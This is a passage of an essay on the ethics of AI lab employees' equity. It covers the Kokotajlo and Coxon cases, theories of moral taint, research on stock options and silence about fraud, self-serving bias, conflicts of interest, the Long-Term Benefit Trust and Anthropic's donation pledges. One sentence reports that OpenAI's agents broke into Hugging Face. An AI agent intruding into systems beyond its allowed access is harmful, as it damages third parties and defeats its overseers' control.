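Once OpenAI released former staff in May 2024, the threat to their equity became a much weaker excuse for silence, though it did not disappear at once. The original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email from OpenAI was unclear. OpenAI told Barnes by email that it would release her from the nondisparagement clause and from a nonsolicitation clause, which typically bans poaching a company's staff or clients, but not from the rest of the agreement. The employee from 2017 noticed that the secrecy clause still seemed to bar people from saying that OpenAI had released them from anything, and stayed quiet until the company's human resources department gave permission to talk about it. OpenAI also still controlled the share sales.

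Hilton mentioned some of these problems but also thought that most people didn't want to criticise a former employer or attach their names to a controversy. Barnes worried that labs might stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for critics' friends who still worked there. These ordinary reasons justify silence from someone with nothing important to add, but not from someone who knows about a serious danger that nobody else is likely to reveal.

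Such a person could have gone to the authorities even before the release, because the contract allowed it. OpenAI's threat could excuse them for not writing a newspaper article, but it less clearly excuses telling no one at all. Their best defense is that in 2024 no American regulator had clear responsibility for catastrophic risks from AI, so they had hardly anyone in government to tell. Since January 2026, employees in California who work on these risks have been able to report them to the state's attorney general.

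## Kokotajlo and Coxon: does giving up equity remove the taint?

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him his vested equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his first shares there would have vested. But Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, and Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money". If profits from a wrong carry a moral taint, as that phrase suggests, an employee might be able to remove it by giving up the shares.

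### What each man gave up

Kokotajlo described his loss in a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong. He estimated that the equity had made up about 85 percent or more of his family's net worth. He had refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he didn't yet know what he wanted to say and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. He was still not completely free, because he had promised confidentiality when he joined.

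Kokotajlo probably didn't lose his equity. Quartz reported that OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, writes that OpenAI "initially" made his equity conditional, which suggests that it later dropped the condition.

Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He also said the financial cost had barely affected his decision.

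At Stanford University in November 2026, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. He didn't name the organisations and hasn't disclosed how much the shares are worth.

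### Taint that attaches to the benefit

Parr's theory of taint starts from a variation on the embezzlement case. Wrongdoer steals from Victim to enrich Recipient, but later compensates Victim in full from other funds. Nobody owes Victim anything now, yet Parr thinks Recipient should still give up her gain. In his view, a good is tainted when someone commits an injustice intending to put it in the recipient's hands. Recipient can stop Wrongdoer's plan from succeeding by giving up the money.

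Parr supports this with two cases. A was born with two eyes and B with none. C was born with one eye, and her parents stole a second for her from an unknown victim, while D was born with none. Surgeons could painlessly move an eye from A to B or from C to D, but they can do only one operation. Parr thinks they should take the eye from C. This might deter thieves, but he thinks we would favour it even if it didn't, and he concludes that the stolen eye is tainted.

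A simpler explanation is that C has a weaker claim to her second eye, whatever her parents intended, because it came from someone else, while A was born with both of hers. Suppose a hospital had given C another patient's eye by mistake. No one would have planned an injustice, but it would still seem better to take that eye from C than to take one from A.

Parr's definition also fits AI lab equity only loosely. A lab grants shares mainly to attract and keep staff. If it takes wrongful risks partly to make its shareholders rich, an employee's gain could be an intended result of the wrong. If the gain is only a side effect, it is not tainted in Parr's sense, and he would treat it like any other good luck. He also focuses on plans that use someone as a mere means, but a lab doesn't need the public to be in danger to make money.

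Even if the shares are tainted, forfeiting them may not frustrate anyone's plan. The lab wanted the employee's work and has already received it, so a forfeit just makes the work cheaper. Parr thinks the proceeds of injustice should go first to the people who have suffered most from injustice, whether or not they suffered from this particular one. He would therefore have more reason to recommend selling the shares and giving them the money than returning the shares to the company. He also makes an exception for waste, so nobody has to give up a tainted good if that would mean destroying it.

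If the taint comes from the benefit, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign removed none of it once OpenAI let him keep his units. He then benefited in the same way as a colleague who had signed. Coxon has no taint from the Anthropic shares because he never owned them, but his OpenAI shares remain tainted until he gives the proceeds away.

### Taint that attaches to the person

On another view, a person becomes tainted through a connection with wrongdoers. Philosophers also call this moral pollution, as in Kwame Anthony Appiah's *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1991). The philosopher Marina Oshana describes taint as damage to a person's moral character that can come from circumstances outside their control, such as their heritage. It doesn't require carelessness or ill will. She thinks the right response is shame and an effort to atone. Someone who discovers their grandfather made the family fortune by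 trading slaves might feel ashamed and want to make amends, even though they have done nothing wrong.

Giving up equity can't remove this kind of taint, because it doesn't change whom a person worked with. It could be part of an effort to atone, but so could speaking out, which Kokotajlo did whether or not he kept his equity.

Coxon also did more than associate with OpenAI. The Free Press Journal reports that he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of the company's most widely used models. If building it was wrong, he is complicit because of that work, whatever he does with his shares.

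A person's past guilt can affect how we should treat them even when they are no longer dangerous. In *Moral taint*, Øverland imagines two people drowning when we can save only one. One of them has just culpably killed an innocent person but won't kill again. Øverland argues that we shouldn't flip a coin to decide whom to save. If the killer had been paid for the murder, giving the fee to charity would hardly restore their equal claim to rescue. But this case concerns someone's own culpable act, so it doesn't show that innocent colleagues can be tainted too.

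### Is taint only a feeling?

Sceptics think people who talk of taint mistake a feeling for a moral fact. Pierce (2006), in *Moral Pollution*, considers scientists who refused to use the results of Nazi experiments. The experiments were wrong, but Pierce can't see how their wrongness could pass into the results without some "spooky property". Pierce accepts that using the results would be objectionable if it encouraged more such experiments, but that objection is about consequences. By the same reasoning, money from OpenAI shares is morally no different from any other money.

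The forum post *Moral contagion heuristic* treats the feeling of taint as a common cognitive bias. The writer's seven-year-old daughter was embarrassed because her mother had gone roller-skating with pink eyebrows, even though she knew they weren't hers. People may judge employees in a similarly irrational way for having worked near someone who did wrong.

Hannah Arendt is more careful in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), where she argues that we can be responsible for things other people did, in the sense of being liable, but not guilty of them. A presenter of Philosophy Talk's *Tainted by the Sins of Our Fathers?* gives the example of a parent who is liable for a crash caused by an underage driver. An innocent employee, like Recipient, might therefore owe money without being guilty.

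The first commenter on Pierce's post replied with the benefit view. That view can give people a good reason to give up money, but it doesn't depend on the idea of taint.

Oshana has a better reply, because she doesn't claim that guilt spreads between people. Shame can be appropriate without guilt. Suppose a former employee tells friends "we built that" whenever people praise the company's model. If the model then hurts someone, it would be odd for them to say the harm had nothing to do with them. Taint in this sense depends on how closely people identify with the company, so selling their shares would do little to remove it.

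Feelings of taint can also have good effects. *Moral Contamination, Emotion, and the Global Anti-Apartheid Movement* (Manulak 2024) describes how activists used disgust to build support for isolating South Africa, presenting apartheid as a disease and campaigning for boycotts and travel restrictions. But a feeling can be useful without being accurate, and feelings of taint could also do harm. A researcher who could make a lab's models much safer might refuse the job just to avoid feeling tainted.

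Taint therefore gives an employee at most a weak reason to give up shares. The effects of giving them up matter more.

### Who gains when a critic forfeits shares?

Suppose a critic forfeits $2 million of shares in a company worth $100 billion, and the company cancels them. The company is worth as much as before, so its other shareholders, including the people the critic accuses of endangering everyone, gain $2 million between them. A colleague with $10 million of shares gains about $200, and a founder who owns a tenth of the company gains about $200,000. If the company instead gives the shares to a new recruit, they help pay for the critic's replacement.

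The critic could do more good by selling the shares to an outside investor and spending the money on scrutiny of the labs. One possible recipient is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, so $2 million would equal about an eighteenth of its funding. Stan also reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Organisations hoping to receive it therefore have a reason to want the labs' shares to do well.

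Some people in the LessWrong discussion wanted donors to compensate Kokotajlo. If OpenAI had cancelled his units and donors had fully covered his loss, he would have lost no money, and the donors' money would in effect have gone to OpenAI's other shareholders. One participant preferred to pay for a legal challenge, partly because this would avoid rewarding OpenAI. Compensation would have encouraged others to refuse the contract, but also made refusing a weaker sign of sincerity.

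Another participant asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Someone replied that signing such an agreement should probably disqualify a person from leading work on AI safety, especially on policy, so his freedom to speak was worth more than the donation. This is a much better reason for accepting the loss than a wish to be rid of tainted money. Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity if he stayed free to criticise OpenAI, but losing it wasn't his aim.

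### When a sacrifice makes a warning more credible

After Coxon resigned, NDTV argued that each person who gives up significant money to raise the alarm makes the warning harder to dismiss. For example, suppose 100 people are ready to issue the same warning, 60 because they believe it and 40 because they want attention. If speaking meant giving up a fortune, perhaps 30 of the believers and 5 of the attention-seekers would still do it. The share of speakers who believe the warning would then rise from 60 percent to about 86 percent.

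Giving up equity is evidence that people believe what they say, but they could still be wrong. It also isn't the only evidence of sincerity, since Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger while still working at Anthropic.

Keeping shares can even make a critic more credible. Coxon loses money if he persuades people that OpenAI is reckless and its value falls, so his shares are a reason to believe his criticism of OpenAI. The shares also make his criticism of Anthropic more suspect, because OpenAI could gain from a rival's troubles. He could also profit if warnings about extremely powerful AI make investors more excited about the labs.

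According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, some supporters of faster AI development saw Coxon's resignation as part of a plot to bring in regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Such regulations could make OpenAI's shares more valuable. Coxon says the decision to leave was his own. His promise to donate the shares' value makes it harder to accuse him of seeking personal profit, but he still has a reason to care about the price until he sells, because a higher price would mean a larger donation.

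Selling isn't always possible, though. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former researcher with $700,000 of OpenAI equity that he considered overvalued but couldn't sell. A critic in that position could still disclose the holding and promise the proceeds to someone else.

### Vested and unvested shares

Anyone who resigns, even for a better-paid job, loses their unvested shares, which are pay for a period of work they haven't finished. Vested shares are pay for work already done, so giving them up is usually the greater sacrifice. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of what his family owned. If Coxon's Anthropic grant was due to vest evenly over four years, he would have received an eighth of it by waiting two more months.

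Still, Coxon had already worked four of the six months he needed, so he gave up more than someone who turns down a job offer. Staying for the other two would have meant working for a company he thought was gambling with people's lives, and by resigning he stopped contributing to its work. Kokotajlo had already decided to leave when he refused to sign, so his refusal didn't change what his work had contributed, but it did keep him from promising to stay silent.

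The vesting date is also a poor moral dividing line, because companies choose it. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped its six-month wait in December 2025. Coxon had the same wait at Anthropic. If Anthropic had dropped it, he could have left after four months with a twelfth of his grant. His reasons for resigning would have been the same, but he would have had more shares.

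Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Leaving later is weaker evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that they stayed for the money. Some may have spent those years trying to change their companies.

### Is a critic who keeps shares a hypocrite?

A hypocrite pretends to live by a standard, or blames others for breaking it while excusing themselves. Coxon didn't pretend, since he agreed with Reich that he could take the moral high ground by giving up his shares, and admitted he was dodging the question. But calling the shares blood money implies he thought it was wrong to keep them, so he was at least failing to live up to his own standard.

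His defence that a donation wouldn't change anything was also weak. If the money was tainted, he had a reason to give it up even if nobody benefited. And a donation could have changed something, for example by paying a researcher to examine the labs' safety claims.

Critics who have never said that owning the shares is wrong can keep theirs without hypocrisy. An employee can hold shares and argue that governments should slow the labs down, just as a driver can campaign for lower speed limits without selling their car. The employee would be hypocritical if they condemned colleagues for keeping their shares. Coxon mainly demands political action to slow the companies down, and the case for that doesn't depend on what he does with his money.

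Coxon is also unsure whether he should have resigned. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to a lab. If he did, the lab would probably offer him new shares, and donating his old ones wouldn't settle whether he should accept them.

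## Stock options and unreported fraud: does a stake distort judgment?

Employees who own part of a company have a financial reason to overlook its faults, or to notice them and say nothing. It is hard to tell whether this happens at AI labs, because nobody yet knows how dangerous the labs' work is. Accounting fraud is easier to study, since investigators can later compare what a company reported with the truth.

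*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines companies that shareholders had accused of misreporting their finances. These companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while they were misreporting, and those that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower. The researchers think managers may have used options to keep staff quiet.

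### Options at companies accused of fraud

The sample came from a Stanford database of shareholder lawsuits and covered 784 cases against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Columbia Business School (2016). The researchers compared these companies with every company in an executive pay database that had no alleged violation. They inferred how many options went to staff below the top executives and expressed that number as a percentage of the company's shares.

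Posner (2016) reports that, from the start of the misreporting until its discovery, the accused companies granted staff options over an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at the comparison companies. After the violations became public, the figure fell to 1.67 percent. But the accused companies had already been granting 2.17 percent before the misreporting began. If the comparison companies' rate was steady, well over half of the gap existed by then.

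The difference between companies with and without a whistleblower is larger. Companies where an employee went to regulators or the media had granted options over 1.37 percent of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44 percent, or 78 percent more, at companies where nobody did. Staff's total option holdings were also smaller at companies with a whistleblower, covering 3.47 percent of the shares compared with 6.14 percent at those without.

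Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, notes that whistleblowers targeted only about a tenth of the companies, so the comparison depends on roughly 66 companies. The sample also leaves out companies that nobody caught. If options do keep staff quiet, the sample may be missing the companies where options worked best, so the true effect could be larger than it looks.

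The researchers knew roughly how many options each company's staff held, but not what any particular employee owned or had noticed. They call their evidence "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why people kept quiet. Even if options do cause silence, the data can't show whether they also distort judgment. A clerk who spots fake invoices might understand what they are and keep quiet to protect her options. She might instead persuade herself that the invoices are an innocent mistake, in which case the options may have changed what she believes.

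### Other reasons for the link

Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, finds the evidence intriguing but "puzzling in several respects". He suggests that a company short of cash might pay staff in options and might also manipulate its accounts because it is in trouble. Alternatively, a company that has inflated its share price might find options a cheap way to pay people. Neither explanation requires managers to be using options to buy silence.

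In *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) tested both ideas on 9,508 company-years of data from 2004 to 2016. They found that companies whose staff received more options managed their earnings more, for example by giving customers overly generous credit or making more goods than they needed. Neither of Sloan's explanations accounted for this. But the tests concerned earnings management at companies in general, so Sloan could still be right about whistleblowing. The researchers also couldn't tell whether staff or executives were responsible for the practices.

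Each employee may have had little at stake. The difference in option holdings between companies with and without a whistleblower was 2.67 percent of the shares. At an invented company worth $1 billion with 2,000 staff, that would be about $13,350 per employee. If news of the fraud cut the share price by 30 percent, the extra options would lose at most about $4,000 in value per employee. An AI lab employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1.5 million from the same fall. If sums like $4,000 silenced people, lab equity should worry us a great deal. If they were too small to matter, something else explains the link between options and unreported fraud, and we can learn less about AI labs from the study.

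Optimism could be one explanation for the link between stock options and unreported fraud. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson cite earlier research suggesting that companies pay in options when staff are too optimistic about what the company is worth. Employees who trust the company would happily accept options and also be slow to suspect fraud, even if the options had no effect on what they thought.

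An experiment can rule out such explanations by giving people different stakes at random. Scheetz and colleagues did this with 211 participants, who said how likely they would be to report a fraud. In some versions the stock options were about to vest, and in others they would vest much later. The exercise price was either below the market price, which made the options valuable, or above it.

When options were about to vest, participants whose options were valuable were more willing to report the fraud than those whose options were worthless. When vesting was far away, those with worthless options were more willing. One possible reason is that half of the participants who held options said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud. This would generally be illegal, but a person who has sold has less to lose by reporting. The study is an unpublished draft about what people say they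 would do, so it can't overturn the evidence from real companies, but it suggests that a larger stake doesn't always make people less willing to report.

*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in stock they could sell freely. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when they stood to receive a large reward for it, but less likely when they didn't. A lock-up may therefore discourage an AI lab employee from warning about a danger that breaks no law, because such a warning is unlikely to earn a reward.

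Accounting fraud is also an imperfect model because it usually involves hiding bad news from investors, whereas AI labs openly tell investors that the technology could be catastrophic. Physical safety is a closer comparison. The University of Exeter's *Awarding stocks to CEOs can increase workplace misconduct* describes a study that linked chief executives' stock options to more health and safety violations at their companies. Chief executives have far more control over safety than most staff, so this evidence applies better to the labs' founders than to ordinary employees.

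### Bias without dishonesty

An AI lab employee has to make a much vaguer judgment than a clerk looking at fake invoices. Research on self-serving bias, the tendency to find something more convincing or fair when it suits us, is therefore more relevant to whether shares affect what people believe.

In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of participants played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same evidence from a real case. Each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The pairs then tried to agree on a settlement while their legal costs rose. When participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards.

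Since the experimenters assigned the roles, the result can't be due to optimistic people choosing to be plaintiffs. The bonus for accuracy suggests that participants believed their guesses. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias arises because people who already know their side give more weight to the evidence that helps it. They also found a similar bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

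Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results. In two earlier experiments, reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) gave negotiators a dispute in which failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. The negotiators still tended to see outcomes that favoured their own side as fair.

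Don Moore, Max Bazerman and colleagues found that people can also become biased on behalf of a client. Their participants valued a fictional company while playing its seller, its buyer, or an auditor working for one of them. Afterwards the auditors gave private estimates, and the experimenters paid them according to how close they came to the view of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still valued the company about 30 percent higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors. The auditors no longer had any reason to please their clients, so they had probably come to believe their own valuations.

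In another of the group's studies, 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Despite their training, they were about 30 percent more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them.

These experiments involved small sums or none. A bigger stake could make the bias worse, or it could make people check their reasoning more carefully. It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from money. A person who plays a plaintiff for half an hour may start to take the plaintiff's side because of the role alone. AI lab employees have built up years of loyalty, friendship and ambition at their company, so some bias would probably remain even if they sold all their shares.

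### A conflict of interest needs no bad decision

In 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's health. Under this definition, a surgeon who owns shares in the company that makes a hip implant has a conflict even if she recommends the implant only to patients who need it.

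The surgeon can meet the definition without having done anything wrong. Her patients can't see her reasons, and the auditors' private estimates suggest that she may not see them clearly either. A rule that required proof of bias would therefore miss most of it. Thompson also wanted to protect confidence in professional judgment, which patients may reasonably lose if they learn about her shares, even if her advice was good.

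The same reasoning applies to the employee with $5 million in shares who has to decide whether to delay a model. The company is at fault for giving the decision to someone with so much to lose, even if the employee decides correctly. The employee may share the fault if they could easily have passed the decision to someone else. Thompson judged the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest was to influence the judgment and how much harm a bad judgment could do. This conflict would be severe because the holding is large and a bad decision could be catastrophic.

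But many employees with shares don't have a conflict in this sense, because nobody relies on their judgment about safety. A cook in the company canteen has the same financial interest as a safety tester but doesn't approve any models. If the cook speaks publicly about how careful the company is, though, listeners should know about the shares.

### Do AI lab employees underrate the danger?

Many lab employees are openly worried about what they are building. In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. By September, more than 1,300 had signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan.

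Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and was "not clearly on track to" have one (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic was preparing for its listing at the time, so he would be unlikely to write this if he cared only about the share price.

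His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually have more shares, so if he is right, this counts against the view that shares simply make people complacent. But senior staff may be more concerned because they know more about the models, or because some of them were already worried when they joined early on. One manager's impression is also weak evidence.

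Frank statements about the danger don't show that money has no influence, because a person can be honest about the risk and biased about what to do next. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that it would be 12 percent without their company. They can then keep the job and the shares with a clear conscience. But if the chance would really be 9 percent without the company, their work is making things worse. There is hardly any evidence to settle which figure is right, so a self-serving bias could do the most damage here. The employee could accept that AI is dangerous and still justify staying by overestimating how much better their own company is than its rivals.

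The signatures are also compatible with some bias. A coordinated slowdown would probably cost a lab's shareholders less than stopping alone, since rivals would have to slow down too. An employee who supports a coordinated slowdown but rejects stopping alone may have a sound argument about competition, or may be choosing the cheaper option. Both motives probably play a part, and the employee may not know how much each contributes.

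Staff could also agree with their company because people who believe in it join and stay. Suppose a lab makes offers to 500 people who think it reduces the risk and 500 who think it increases it. If 60 percent of the believers and 10 percent of the doubters accept, it hires 300 believers and 50 doubters, so 86 percent of its new staff believe in it. If 5 percent of the believers and 30 percent of the doubters then leave each year, the figure rises to about 92 percent after two years, although nobody has changed their mind and shares have had no effect.

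This would mean that money didn't sway the individual employees, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust their consensus. When 92 percent of staff say that their company makes the world safer, the figure partly reflects who accepted the job. Shares could even reduce this effect by persuading doubters to stay until their shares vest, though they would then have a reason to talk themselves out of their doubts.

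None of the studies of options or bargaining described here included AI lab staff. A direct test would have to compare similar employees whose stakes differ by accident. OpenAI's 2024 tender offer would have been a good opportunity, because only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell. Before and after the sale, researchers could have asked staff anonymously how dangerous they thought the company's work was. If people who had just qualified to sell became more worried than people who had just missed the cutoff, that would suggest that holding the units had affected their judgment. The test would still be flawed, because suddenly having millions in cash may change people's views for other reasons.

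### Does a biased belief excuse the employee?

An employee who sincerely believes the company acts rightly normally has a good excuse, but the excuse depends on how the employee came to believe it.

In an 1877 essay, the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner suspects that the ship needs repairs, but he tells himself that it has survived many storms and that he should trust in Providence. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief. He also thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

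Clifford's verdict fits our definition of risk imposition, which doesn't require that anyone comes to harm. But the shipowner could have asked a carpenter to look at the hull, whereas an AI lab employee can't find out from any inspection whether their company will cause a catastrophe, and even experts who own no shares disagree about it. An employee who has read the critics carefully and still thinks they are wrong therefore has a much better excuse than the shipowner.

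An employee who has avoided the critics is more like the doctor in Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*. The doctor damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen, not knowing the danger because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. He is to blame for his ignorance, but philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the injury.

Neglect of this kind is worse when money is the reason for it. Suppose two employees leave the same critical report unread. One is caring for a sick parent and has no time. The other suspects that the report would make it hard to keep his shares. They contribute equally to what the company does next, but the second has a much weaker excuse because he stayed ignorant in order to profit.

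Most biased people don't do this deliberately. The sellers' auditors seem to have been sincere, and it would be harsh to treat them like the man who avoids the report. But once people know that a stake tends to distort judgment, we can fairly expect them to take precautions. An Anthropic employee could ask whether the careful-lab argument would convince them if someone at OpenAI made it. They could also ask a well-informed friend who owns no AI shares to look for weaknesses in their reasoning. If they do this and are still wrong, their mistake is largely excusable, however much equity they own.

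Employees with shares could also adjust their estimates. If people with shares typically estimate a risk to be half as high as similar people without shares do, an employee who thinks the risk is 1 percent has some reason to raise it to 2 percent. But nobody has measured the size or even the direction of the bias for AI. Critics can have a stake too, since a warning can bring them donations, jobs or fame. If everyone with a stake corrected by guesswork, their estimates might be no better than before.

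### Disclosure, timing and disinterested trustees

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy, can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants estimated the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly. Advisers who had looked more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

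Advisers with an incentive to inflate their suggestions gave an average of about $20 when they kept the incentive secret and about $24 when the participant knew about it. Perhaps they felt entitled to exaggerate after giving a warning, or expected the participant to discount their advice. Participants did discount it, but not by enough. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, so disclosure helped the advisers and left the participants worse off.

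Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In 2014 Loewenstein and Sunita Sah reported that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. At an AI lab, disclosure among colleagues would achieve little, because nearly everyone has shares. But if people who approve safety tests had to publish their holdings, some might sell. Pledging the shares to charity would remove less of the conflict than selling them, since a donor may still want the price to rise.

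In the 1995 experiment, people were much less biased when they read the evidence before they knew which side they were on. This suggests an easier precaution. Before anyone sees the test results, a lab could decide which results would stop a launch. Before learning how many shares they will get, job candidates could write down what would make them resign. People can easily reinterpret such promises later, but if the promises are in writing, they can at least see that they have changed their minds.

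People can also reduce the bias after they have taken a side. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) tested this with the same kind of lawsuit. When participants were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, only 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of pairs who were not asked. An AI lab could ask everyone who supports a launch to write down the best reasons against it. This would take little effort, though an employee with $500,000 at stake may write a weak list.

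A more ambitious solution is to give some power to people who own no shares. Anthropic has tried this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold special shares that let them elect a growing number of directors. According to the prospectus, those shares have no economic value to the trustees.

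Some indirect evidence supports this approach. Holderness and colleagues found that the link between staff options and earnings management was weaker at companies with more independent boards. This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may differ in other ways, but we would expect it if independent directors limited the effects of equity.

However, the trustees don't decide whether to launch a model. They choose directors, who oversee executives, who rely on staff. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board and own large numbers of shares. The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know about its models. If the employees who write the safety reports are biased, the trustees may not discount the reports enough even if they know about the bias, like the participants who knew that their adviser wanted a high estimate. They would be better protected if they could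 send in their own experts, not paid by the company, to test the models.

Trustees also need to be able to act when shareholders object. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate it. Anthropic set up the trust to be free of the founders' and employees' conflict of interest, but they can now overrule the trustees if they act together, although the public might find out.

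Even trustees with complete power could be biased, because they may want to stay on good terms with the founders or may enjoy their association with a famous company. But a trustee doesn't lose $500,000 by approving a delay, which makes it easier to take a report of danger seriously. An employee who does stand to lose money still has to be willing to write that report.

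## Anthropic's donation pledges: does giving the gain away settle the matter?

Jacob Coxon eventually promised to give away the value of his OpenAI shares. At Anthropic, the seven founders and about half the staff have also pledged shares to charity. If they keep their word, they will give up much of what they gained. But a pledge doesn't change the work they did, and it can give them more reason to care about the share price.

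### What the founders and staff have promised

In January 2026, Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. According to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), Amodei was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledge was a response to inequality, so it isn't an admission that Anthropic owes anyone compensation for risk.

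At the listing price, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion. They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each. That is more than the $3.7 billion Forbes estimated each was worth in total when they made the pledge, although Forbes used an older valuation of the company.

The founders can still change their minds. The prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients, according to Canelakes. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, expects them to follow through eventually, but he told Transformer (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*) that very rich people often give little at first.

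The staff program is more definite. Anthropic matches the shares that longer-serving employees pledge three to one, and those that newer employees pledge one to one. Drake Thomas, who has worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, says the higher match covers up to half of an early employee's equity, and the lower match up to a quarter of a later employee's. He describes his own pledge of half his equity as legally binding. He also expects to donate most of the rest, but has made no binding commitment to do so.

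TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the match would add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The match would then average about $2.30 for each dollar pledged, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match.

Anthropic's match is separate from the employee's gain. According to KSL, the company pays it in Class N stock and has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. Issuing them would reduce the other shareholders' combined stake by about 3 percent of the company. An early employee who pledges half their shares gives up only that half, though the match lets them direct twice their whole holding to charity.

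Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The fund's stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but Anthropic hasn't announced when it will distribute the money.

Because of the lock-up, many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds. A donor gives shares or cash to a charity that runs such a fund, usually gets a tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The donor can't take it back, but the fund doesn't have to pay out any of it in a given year. Employees who expect an AI catastrophe within ten years would have to recommend grants quickly if they wanted the money to help prevent it.

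OpenAI staff have less control over when they give, because the company is still private and decides who can sell. Anyone who can't transfer shares directly to a charity could sell them in a tender offer and donate the cash, but American donors usually owe tax on the gain. If tax took 30 percent, $1 million of stock would provide $700,000 for charity. The same amount of Anthropic stock, given directly with a 3-for-1 match, would provide $4 million.

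### How much should they give up, and who else should pay?

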